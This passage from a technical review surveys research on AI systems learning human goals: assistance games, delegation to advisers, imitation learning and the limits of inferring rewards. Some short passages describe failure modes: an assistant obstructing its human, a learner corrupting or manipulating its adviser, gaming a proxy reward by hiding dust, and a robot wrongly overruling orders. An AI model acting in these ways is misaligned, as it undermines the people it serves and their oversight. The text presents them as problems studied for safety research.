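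In one experiment, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some were just doing the task, while others were showing a partner where the reward was. People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also have led to another goal, so going up first was clearer. On three trials per goal, people who were showing took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the others. They chose it more often even though their arrival would have shown the partner which goal it was anyway.

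A second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe or carry a two-point penalty. People who only had to reach the finish took efficient routes. Those demonstrating which colours were safe wandered over the safe tiles and sometimes went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, but won about as many points. A standard learning algorithm with no model of teaching inferred the rewards more accurately from these demonstrations than from the other group's routes.

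### When the human isn't teaching

The reasoning about Bob fails badly if Bob wasn't thinking about you. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is always allowed. When grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking somewhere uses each surface half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

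Suppose the robot starts at even odds that grass is forbidden and sees someone on the pavement. That probability rises to two thirds if the robot assumes the person is an ordinary walker, and to one if it assumes the person is a teacher. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher may therefore never take the short cut across the lawn, while one that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker is only more doubtful than it needs to be.

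Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game with a shared payoff. Let *H*<sub>0</sub> be a human who just does the task and *R*<sub>0</sub> the best robot for that human. Let *H*<sub>1</sub> be a human who adapts to *R*<sub>0</sub> and does at least as well with it, and *R*<sub>1</sub> the best robot for *H*<sub>1</sub>. If *U* is the payoff, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

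The first step holds because *R*<sub>0</sub> is the best partner for *H*<sub>0</sub>, the second because *H*<sub>1</sub> does at least as well as *H*<sub>0</sub> when the robot is *R*<sub>0</sub>, and the last because *R*<sub>1</sub> is the best partner for *H*<sub>1</sub>. The worst combination is a robot that expects teaching and a human who doesn't teach.

Both robots were then tested on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As expected, the robot that assumed it was being taught did worst with people who were just doing the task. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the simpler robot. That difference wasn't statistically significant, though in simulations with ideal teachers the robot that assumed it was being taught had clearly done better.

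One reason is that people vary. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, while the other robot's hardly changed. This effect was too small to fully explain the result with real people, who must have differed from the model in other ways too.

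Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers better didn't help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse at revealing goals. One model in the example matches the frequency of every behaviour exactly, while another swaps some of the frequencies. The learner identifies the goals better with the second model because it also wrongly assumes that both goals are equally common, and the two mistakes partly cancel out.

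This seems a good reason to start with the simpler robot unless there is a clear sign of teaching, such as Bob catching your eye. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on robots that are easy for people to teach. The simpler robot can still benefit from a good teacher, as the standard algorithm did with the coloured tiles.

### Programs that choose the demonstrations

When the teacher is a program, the designer can work out what it should show. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) considers a teacher that picks each demonstration based on the learner's progress, as a driving instructor spends the next lesson on reverse parking if the pupil keeps getting it wrong.

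The first teacher knows everything about the learner, including the current weights λ<sub>t</sub> in its estimate of the reward function. It also knows the weights λ\* that would make the learner behave well. It chooses each demonstration to bring the learner's updated weights as close as possible to λ\*. If suitable demonstrations are available and the learner can represent the task, the number needed to bring the learner's shortfall in reward below ε grows only as log(1/ε). Halving the permitted shortfall adds only a fixed number of demonstrations.

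Nobody has this much information about a real pupil. A second teacher therefore gives the learner a few tests after every five demonstrations, then demonstrates the situation where the learner's reward differs most from the teacher's.

In a simple driving simulator, the learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones but still had to learn to stay off the grass, keep away from pedestrians and avoid a lane reserved for cars with several passengers. It learned much faster from both teachers than from one that picked demonstrations at random, and the second teacher did nearly as well as the first. Without being given a curriculum, the second teacher chose mainly lanes that required the missing skills.

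The teacher could also get stuck on one lane. In another test, the reserved lane was desirable unless police were present, in which case using it incurred a large penalty. The learner could only add up a separate score for each feature, so it couldn't represent this exception. Because the learner kept failing, the teacher kept demonstrating the same lane. Overall, the learner did worse than one with a random teacher, which moved on to other lanes. The problem disappeared once the learner could represent more complicated rewards.

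### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees the blueprint of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. The building site has 1,100 positions, each can hold one of ten types of block (counting air), and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The pair gains a point for every correct change and loses one for every wrong change.

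They first fixed a simulated human and looked for the assistant that would work best with it. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build very little because an assistant that doesn't know the blueprint mostly puts blocks in the wrong place early in training. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game. Such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The best version of PPO built only 7% of the house.

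The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

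To choose a simulated human for training the assistant, the researchers recorded five people building houses and compared how much of a house the people and various models finished in five minutes. The people finished 42%. Models that only maximised reward finished over 95%, and the best models that only imitated the recordings finished less than 20%. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 44% and also predicted people's moves fairly well, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

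They then tested AssistanceZero with people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated a human expert's recorded help, and with the expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero's response to corrections impressed them. If a wall was too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, AssistanceZero would break the rest.

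This is strong evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, although the assistant still clearly falls short of a human expert. The study didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings, the method assistance games are supposed to improve on, because it is hard to rate a single small action, such as a step to the left. During training, the program also had access to the house each simulated human wanted and could score every block, an advantage the owner of the flat can't offer. To train a cleaning robot this way, someone would first have to write down a realistic range of owners and what each wants done about the rug.

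Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train a chatbot similarly. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, which the chatbot would have to discover, and another model, given the task, would judge the result. The chatbot would still get a low score if it fooled the simulated user, but asking a useful question would help it do better later in the conversation. For a programming assistant, the hidden task could be a set of tests, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

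### Agreeing on what a choice means

The most serious theoretical objection is that a shared reward doesn't determine how the players should interpret each other. Hadfield-Menell gives an example in which a robot will later have to decide whether to cross lava, but there is no lava where the human demonstrates, so the human can't show directly whether they mind it. But if two routes to the target are equally good, the players could let the left route mean "avoid lava" and the right route mean "lava is fine".

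The human and the robot could also use the opposite code, which would work just as well. If the human follows one code and the robot the other, the robot will get it wrong every time. In a third equilibrium, the human picks a route at random and the robot ignores it. Neither can do better by changing alone, although both would gain if they adopted a code together. Finding the best pair of policies is therefore not enough, because nobody can make the human follow their part. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that finding the best pair may still be useful for training people to be better teachers.

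Laidlaw and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing a model of the human and finding the best assistant for it, instead of looking for an equilibrium. The result then depends on the model, which is the other main objection. In the paperclip game, a person with θ = 0.2 might make one paperclip and one staple for variety. The robot would then make 50 of each, worth 50 points, when 90 staples would have been worth 72. To address this, Laidlaw and colleagues learn the model from recordings, try the assistant with models it wasn't trained on, and then test it with people. This can show that a model is good enough for a particular job. A later section discusses what happens when it isn't.

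*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that even with the shortcut for the cooking game, planning over beliefs is too slow for a robot to do while it works. It instead has the robot look only a short way ahead and consider only a few rounds of reasoning about what the human expects it to expect. When a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty, this gives the exact solution to the whole game.

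The players might also learn to coordinate over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives each player a separate algorithm, so they don't need a central planner. In the long run, the pair is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. The guarantee holds only if the human follows their algorithm too.

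All these versions assume that the human knows θ, but real owners have never thought about most of what a robot might do. Hadfield-Menell's thesis also studies a person who is still finding out what they like. The person and a robot face several slot machines, and the person tells the robot which one to play but doesn't know at first which is best. The pair can learn as fast as possible if the person uses each request to encode what they have seen so far. But if the robot misreads the code, the results can be arbitrarily bad, and someone who doesn't know the code will probably name the machine they currently like best.

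## Learners that hand decisions to an adviser

A learner that doesn't know what to do can let a person who knows the goal choose the action, then learn from the choice. This is *delegation*, and the person is the *adviser*. The human in an assistance game may have to plan how to teach, but an adviser only has to choose the next action. Delegation is most useful when some mistakes can't be undone.

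### Mistakes that can't be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains the difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In the first, action *a* earns a point every round, while action *b* puts the learner permanently in a place where it earns nothing, which Kosoy calls a *trap*. In the second, *a* and *b* are swapped. A learner can't tell the worlds apart before its first move, so every learner does badly in at least one of them.

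Researchers measure such failures by *regret*, the value a learner loses compared with the best policy for the same world:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}[U_t] - E_{\pi}[U_t].$$

*U*<sub>t</sub> is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a horizon of about *t* rounds, with later rounds counting for less. A learner has learned its task if its regret shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. One early blunder barely lowers the average over a million rounds, but falling into a trap lowers it by the same amount however long the horizon is.

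Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the world restarts after each attempt. Learners built on those assumptions try everything, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. A very cautious learner may instead refuse to try anything new, because any untried action could be a trap. An adviser can help with both problems, since the learner can see which actions a competent person takes before trying them itself.

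### An adviser who knows the goal

In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Kosoy proved that handing decisions to an adviser can work even when the learner never sees the reward. The adviser knows the reward and how the world works, and the learner knows neither. Each round, the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser's action takes effect and the learner sees it.

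Suppose a robot runs a machine with three unlabelled switches. One makes a part the owner wants, another makes a part the owner will throw away, and the third permanently breaks the machine. The robot can't tell good parts from bad ones.

The theorem lets the adviser make mistakes, but the best action has to be their most likely choice, and they have to avoid other actions more strongly the more those actions cost. If *L*(*a*) is the value lost by taking action *a* once and acting perfectly afterwards, and *a*\* is the best action, then

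$$P(\text{adviser picks } a) \le e^{-\beta(t)\,L(a)}\, P(\text{adviser picks } a^*).$$

β(*t*), which measures how rational the adviser is, must grow faster than *t*<sup>2/3</sup>. For example, with a horizon of a million rounds, *t*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000, and an adviser with β = 100,000 has ten times that value.

| Switch | Share of value lost | How often the adviser uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted part | 0 | 52.5% |
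| Unwanted part | one millionth | 47.5% |
| Breaks the machine | nearly all | practically never |

This adviser is hardly better than chance at choosing between the parts, but is extremely careful with the machine. If the robot delegates 10,000 times, it should see the adviser use the first switch about 5,250 times and the second about 4,750 times. That gap is too large to be chance, so the robot can use the first switch from then on. It loses about 4,750 good parts by delegating, or half a percent of the total. If it delegated forever, it would lose almost half the total.

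In general, Kosoy's learner delegates when every action has an expected loss above 1/(β*t*<sup>1/3</sup>). Its remaining hypotheses must then give different predictions of what the adviser would do, so watching the adviser is informative. Each delegation reduces the learner's limited initial uncertainty enough that about *t*<sup>2/3</sup> delegations are sufficient. Each adds a loss of at most about 1/β, for a total of *t*<sup>2/3</sup>/β. Acting alone for about *t* rounds, at a loss of at most 1/(β*t*<sup>1/3</sup>) each, gives the same total. The condition is needed because both totals vanish if β grows faster than *t*<sup>2/3</sup>.

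The learner avoids getting stuck because it can act without being certain. Even falling into a trap loses it at most 1 on this scale, so it can accept a risk that shrinks as the horizon grows. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, including those in which the first switch breaks the machine.

The theorem covers any countable list of hypotheses about the world, the reward and the adviser, provided the true hypothesis is on the list and the adviser meets the condition under every hypothesis. Regret then goes to zero as *t* grows. Any learner that plans optimally from a prior over this list achieves the same result.

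A commenter on Kosoy's essay objected that an adviser who sometimes errs at random must have some chance of falling into a trap, which would break the guarantee over a long enough time. Kosoy replied that the adviser's and learner's policies both depend on the time horizon *t*, and that the adviser becomes more careful as *t* grows. The mathematics is sound, but the theorem doesn't apply to an adviser whose small daily chance of disaster stays the same however long the horizon, as is probably true of most people.

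### Advisers who are corrupted or mistaken

A robot could also damage its adviser by tampering with the channel that carries the adviser's choices, manipulating the adviser, or letting someone else take over the controls. Kosoy calls the resulting situations *corrupt states*, because the adviser's choices in them no longer give evidence about the goal.

The 2017 essay assumes that the learner can avoid corruption for a long time without giving up much value, and that the adviser acts as if the learner would behave as badly as possible after any corruption. Kosoy considers the second assumption much too strong, since a learner that already understood its task might carry on well without an adviser. A later post, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, has a simpler condition, under which an adviser may behave arbitrarily in a corrupt state as long as getting there requires an action that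 the uncorrupted adviser would never take. The learner can then avoid corruption the same way it avoids the third switch. The post also allows for partial corruption.

The guarantee would rule out the robot persuading the owner that a flat only needs to look clean, if the owner would never do anything like that when acting for the robot. But people do talk themselves into lower standards, and the guarantee doesn't cover corruption that the adviser would cause on their own.

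Kosoy proves a weaker result for advisers who act sensibly on beliefs about the world that may be wrong. If the learner's prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated, the learner does about as well as the best policy *according to the adviser's beliefs*. A designer could use this to give a robot their knowledge without writing it all down. But if the adviser wrongly thinks the third switch is harmless, the robot may break the machine.

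### What an observable reward buys

The adviser can be much less skilled if the learner sees the reward. Kosoy showed this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) and gave a more detailed bound in the 2019 paper. An adviser is *ε-sane* if they never take an action that destroys long-term value and always take the best action with probability above ε.

If an adviser never breaks the machine but makes the unwanted part 19 times out of 20, a robot without a reward signal would take that part to be the goal. A robot that sees the reward would learn that the other switch earns a point, and it would learn from the adviser's use of that switch that it is safe. The adviser then only has to show which actions are safe, because the reward shows which are good.

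The 2019 algorithm periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, and delegates if not. The total reward lost grows as *t*<sup>3/4</sup> and the number of delegations as *t*<sup>1/4</sup>, where *t* is 1/(1 − γ) and γ is the discount factor. For a million rounds, *t*<sup>1/4</sup> is about 32, compared with the 10,000 delegations in the earlier example.

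These figures leave out constants, which can be large. Both bounds include a factor of *N*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred hypotheses multiply them by a thousand. The proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas the 2017 theorem allowed far more general worlds. The reward also has to be the right one. A robot scored on how little dust is visible would learn from a sane adviser that the rug is safe, and from its score that hiding dust under the rug is rewarded.

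### When no situation occurs twice

Because real situations rarely repeat exactly, a learner usually can't ask about every one, as it eventually could with a finite number of states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that never sees its payoffs and finds out only what a mentor would do when it asks. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

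They first prove that a learner may have to choose between constant supervision and near-certain disaster, even with a perfect mentor. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer. A learner that rarely asks for help gets none in most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

The learner acts alone in familiar situations and asks its mentor in unfamiliar ones. This can work if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn and if advice carries over between similar situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually call for the same response. Under these conditions, the learner's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

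In a later paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor. The number of questions over *T* rounds grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million rounds, that is about 32,000 questions. With ten it is over 500,000, which most mentors would consider a full-time job. The learner also only aims to match the mentor, while Kosoy's can do far better than its adviser.

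### Demonstrations only after a surprise

Asking in advance takes up the adviser's time even when the learner would have chosen correctly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the human demonstrates only after the learner makes a significant mistake. The human's reward in each task has two parts. The learner knows the part specific to the task, such as a reward for parallel parking, but not the other part, θ\*, which is the same in every task. θ\* might include courtesy, such as not boxing in other cars when parking.

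For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the human is "surprised" and shows the learner what to do. The learner keeps a region of possible values for θ\* and acts as though the true value were at the centre. Each demonstration rules out the half of the region on one side of a line through the centre. The learner encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid and starts again from its centre. For a θ\* made up of *d* numbers between −1 and 1, the total number of surprises is at most

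$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065, regardless of how many tasks there are or who chooses them. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any learner must make at least on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes.

The bound doesn't restrict when surprises occur, so a new kind of task can cause one even after a thousand tasks without any. The learner may also never discover θ\*, because someone who keeps setting the same task reveals little about the parts of θ\* that don't affect that task. Every surprise counts as one mistake, whether it scratches a bumper or kills a pedestrian, so the bound offers no protection from traps unless the human checks each policy before the learner carries it out.

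Amin and colleagues say that a poor policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the human doesn't notice it. By that standard, sweeping dust under the rug isn't a mistake until someone finds the dust. Under Cederborg and Oudeyer's definition, it would be a failure from the start if the owner wanted a clean flat.

### Imitating only when sure

A learner can also try to act as the adviser would, without trying to find the goal. Most guarantees for imitation assume that the environment resets, as when a car is replaced after each crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption.

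The imitator keeps a list of models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act instead. Suppose an imitator learns from a travel agent how to book restaurants for a client. One model gives a probability of two thirds that the agent would request vegetarian options, and another gives one third. The lowest probability is then one third for requesting them and one third for not requesting them, so the imitator hands over the decision in the remaining third of cases. Once it has ruled out one of the models, it no longer needs to hand over the decision.

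Let θ<sub>t</sub> be the probability of asking at step *t*, |*A*| the number of actions, *w* the starting probability of the true model, and α the threshold for taking a model seriously. Then

$$E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator must ask questions less and less often, though it need never stop. With probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the true model stays among those the imitator considers at every step. In that case, any event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator also stays unlikely under the imitator.

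In a simulated travel agency with about half a million models, the imitator needed about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. Clients quit if the recommendations they received were clearly wrong, but none left in any of 20 runs. The formula's bound is far looser than these results, since it limits the sum only to about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup> if all the models start out equally likely.

The safety bound is also loose. It tightens only with the cube of a logarithm as an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, and it loosens over time. An online post about the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, specifies that its limit is taken as events become rarer, not as time passes. The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be on the imitator's list of candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The imitator copies whatever the demonstrator does, whether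 or not it is useful.

An imitator of a trusted policy may not reliably restrain an advanced reinforcement learner. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen et al. (2025) show that such a learner can misbehave despite a penalty for straying from a Bayesian imitation of the policy. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

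### Could a person take the machine's place?

Kosoy's guarantees require an adviser who can take over at any moment without doing anything catastrophic. A backup driver in an automated car can often do this. But someone who doesn't know how nuclear reactors work may cause a disaster if they take over from a robot that is halfway through building one. Even if they act sensibly when left alone, they can't see what the robot was planning or why.

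Kosoy agrees that this is a real problem. She proposes that the adviser keep a diary, recording their reasoning as fully as possible. The robot, which learns what the adviser would consider safe, would have to keep the diary too. An adviser wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so the robot shouldn't either. A critic replied that this amounts to requiring the robot to be transparent. Kosoy answered that delegation would make the robot transparent without a separate technique.

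The idea is promising, but she presented it as a suggestion that still needs formal analysis. It assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects, which is doubtful if the adviser reads the diary and acts on it. For example, a misleading explanation could make a dangerous action look sensible.

In the 2017 follow-up, Kosoy had already called the abilities required of the adviser unrealistic for humans. In a discussion under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she describes her method as starting with simplifying assumptions that preserve some of the core difficulty, then relaxing them. According to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one variant lets the learner deal with catastrophes that the adviser couldn't have dealt with alone. That removes one unrealistic assumption, but the adviser must still avoid causing a new catastrophe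 while the learner watches, for example when operating a half-built reactor.

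## What the teacher's behaviour cannot settle

Kosoy's guarantees hold only if the truth about the world, the goal and the adviser is on the learner's list of hypotheses. Designers write that list and may leave the truth off it, which is called *misspecification*. A longer list is more likely to contain the truth, but several goals on it may then fit everything the teacher does, however long the learner watches. This is a failure of *identifiability*. More data doesn't fix misspecification either, and a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

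### Goals that fit any behaviour

Suppose a robot watches its owner put the dust in the bin every evening and looks for a goal that explains this. One candidate is that the owner doesn't care about the dust or anything else. If every action scores the same, every action is a best action, including using the bin. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible answer. It would equally explain an owner who threw the dust out of the window.

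Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. There are a great many, so they suggested choosing one under which the observed policy is better than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible. This excludes the reward function of an indifferent owner, for whom all policies are equally good. But it is only a rule for breaking ties, and nothing in the owner's behaviour shows that it picks the right goal.

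Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding ten points to every score, or doubling every score, doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguity affects what the robot should do. Suppose the owner walks through the garden to the kitchen every evening. She may like the garden, or she may just want to reach the kitchen. The robot can predict her walk without knowing which is true, but it would need to know before building her a covered passage.

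In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculated how much of the reward function remains unknown when a robot observes a person who usually picks the better actions but sometimes picks others. With *n* situations and *k* actions in each, a reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The person's behaviour determines only *n*(*k* − 1) of them, because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one. With 20 situations and four actions, the robot can learn 60 of the 80 numbers. The missing 20 correspond to how good it is to be in each situation, and without them the robot can't separate what the person enjoys now from what they expect to enjoy later.

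The robot can fill this gap by watching the same person in sufficiently different surroundings. If a builder adds a door that leads straight to the kitchen, the owner's next walk will give the robot new evidence about the goal. Watching two people who have the same goal but different amounts of patience can also be enough. Cao and colleagues proved that such evidence can determine the reward up to an added constant. But the robot has to know how patient each person is and how each environment works. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the robot's estimates can become large errors in the inferred goal.

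### A person and their exact opposite

All this assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns *R* into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The robot sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*).

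Now define an opposite planner, −*p*, which treats any reward function the way *p* would treat its negative. Two minus signs cancel, so

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

One owner wants a clean flat and is good at keeping it clean. Another wants a filthy flat but always does the worst possible thing for that aim. Both put the dust in the bin. They would also behave identically in any other flat, so the new door to the kitchen does not help tell them apart.

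When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, an owner and her opposite are almost equally simple, because the opposite's program is the owner's with two minus signs added.

Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible. One is that the owner wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that she acts perfectly and wants only to do exactly what she does. Each needs only the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour, plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because any complete explanation can be used to compute her behaviour.

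A sensible explanation of the teacher's behaviour probably has to be longer, because it has to describe her mistakes as mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they present this as a conjecture. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is very short.

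If a robot makes no assumptions about people's rationality, then whatever it does, some reward function fits the evidence and makes it lose at least half as much as it possibly could. Suppose the bin is worth 1 and the rug −1, or the other way round. The wrong choice scores 2 points less than the right one. A robot that tosses a coin scores 1 point less on average in both cases, and no other policy has a better worst case.

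Yet people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't get from observation alone. The earlier robot, which worked out its owner's goal and the meaning of her praise together, also relied on such an assumption. Its designers had listed owners who praise good results and owners who always encourage, but none who praise what they dislike.

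### Different goals, same signals

Perfect opposites are far-fetched, but there are more ordinary pairs of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. A robot designed to help Alice that could see Bob's weak cards should tell her to stay in if she wants the money, but to fold if she wants Bob to win.

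If we had Alice's program, we could look in it for a step that estimates the odds from the cards or one that reads Bob's manner. Even then, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we would be trusting that each step is labelled correctly. If Alice were human, we would watch her on other evenings, such as when she already knew Bob's hand. This usually works because we have already ruled out most of the strange explanations of her behaviour.

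For a learner that has to infer both the goal and the signal model, two pairs are indistinguishable if

$$P(f \mid u_1, \Omega_1, \Xi, h) = P(f \mid u_2, \Omega_2, \Xi, h)$$

for every signal *f*, situation Ξ and history *h*. Clara wants the dust gone, so she praises the bin and scolds the robot for using the rug. Dora only needs the flat to look clean, and on reflection would prefer the quicker method. But she grew up in a house where hiding dust was shameful, and she scolds out of habit, just as often as Clara. After each signal, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the two explanations by the same number. If the robot starts out thinking that Clara's is three times as likely as Dora's, it will still think so after a thousand evenings. Testing the owner doesn't help either, because every test has the same expected outcome under both explanations.

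Two goals that the teacher's behaviour cannot distinguish are a problem only if they call for different actions. Clara's and Dora's goals do, since the bin best serves one and the rug best serves the other.

### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is an assumption about human psychology. The brain-reading cursor system broke ties using the assumption that the brain responds more strongly to errors. That assumption came from earlier studies of other people and could not have been learned from the signals in the session.

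Such assumptions make the teacher's goal easier to identify by ruling out possible goals, so a wrong assumption may rule out the true one. People also make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which the order of the questions changed people's reports of their own values.

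A designer could also give the robot several independent sources of information, so that it can use one to interpret another, as Cederborg and Oudeyer propose. Dora may scold the robot for using the rug but look relieved when the job is finished early. If the robot can read faces, it could then tell her from Clara. This works only if the sources don't share a flaw, and Dora's upbringing may have shaped her expressions as well as her words. It also doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because a person's policy includes everything they say and every face they make. The owner's exact opposite would frown and speak just as she does. Extra sources help once the robot can assume something about at least one of them.

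If the tie remains, the robot can average over the goals that are left. As in the earlier example, at even odds it should use the bin, which is worth 6 points on average against 1.5 for the rug. This is a sensible hedge, but if the owner is Dora, for whom the bin is worth 2 and the rug 8, she will get 6 points less than she could have every evening without the robot ever finding out.

The average also depends on the scale of each person's scores, which behaviour may not reveal. If we triple Dora's scores to 6 and 24, her preferences stay the same, but the bin is now worth 8 on average and the rug 9.5, so the robot should switch. Rescaling makes no difference to a robot that pursues only one goal, but it can change the choice of a robot that weighs two goals against each other. The designer therefore has to decide how Clara's points compare with Dora's.

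### Orders that make no sense to the robot

Averaging over the goals the robot is considering can't help if the person's goal isn't among them, and Cederborg accepts that some misspecification is unavoidable. The danger is that the robot will conclude the person made a mistake when it simply doesn't know their goal.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a person who gives a robot an order at every step. The robot can either obey or use all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on its estimate does better than one that simply obeys. It gradually learns to obey only the good orders.

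In the experiments, each order was a choice among ten actions. Ten numbers, called *features*, described each action, and the person's preferences were a set of weights on those features. The researchers gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than if they had followed every order, and eventually learned to do as well as possible.

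Leaving out a relevant feature does more harm than including an irrelevant one. Suppose a robot knows only how fast and how quiet each route through the flat is. One route scores −1 on both, another 0 on both, and a third 1 on both. The owner orders the middle route. No weights on speed and quiet could make it the single best choice, so the robot decides that the owner has made a mistake and ignores her. But the middle route may be the only one that avoids wet paint, and with a feature for wet paint the robot would have understood the order. An irrelevant feature would only have given the robot another possible explanation for her orders.

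Milli and colleagues turned this into a test. Their robot picks the weights that make the orders so far most likely. Given a single order, it should almost always agree, because usually some set of weights makes that order the best choice. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if that had been the only order. If it often wouldn't have, it is probably missing features, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when none were.

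This seems a good precaution for a robot that might otherwise overrule its owner, as Steve's did. But ten orders may not include one about wet paint. Giving the robot more features also makes the other problem worse, because more goals will then fit the same orders.

### What the learner can't see

The cost of a missing feature depends on how much the teacher cares about it. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this by the *teaching risk*. Let *w*\* be the teacher's weights on the features, scaled to have length 1, and let *A* be the learner's view, which turns the true features into what it can observe. Then

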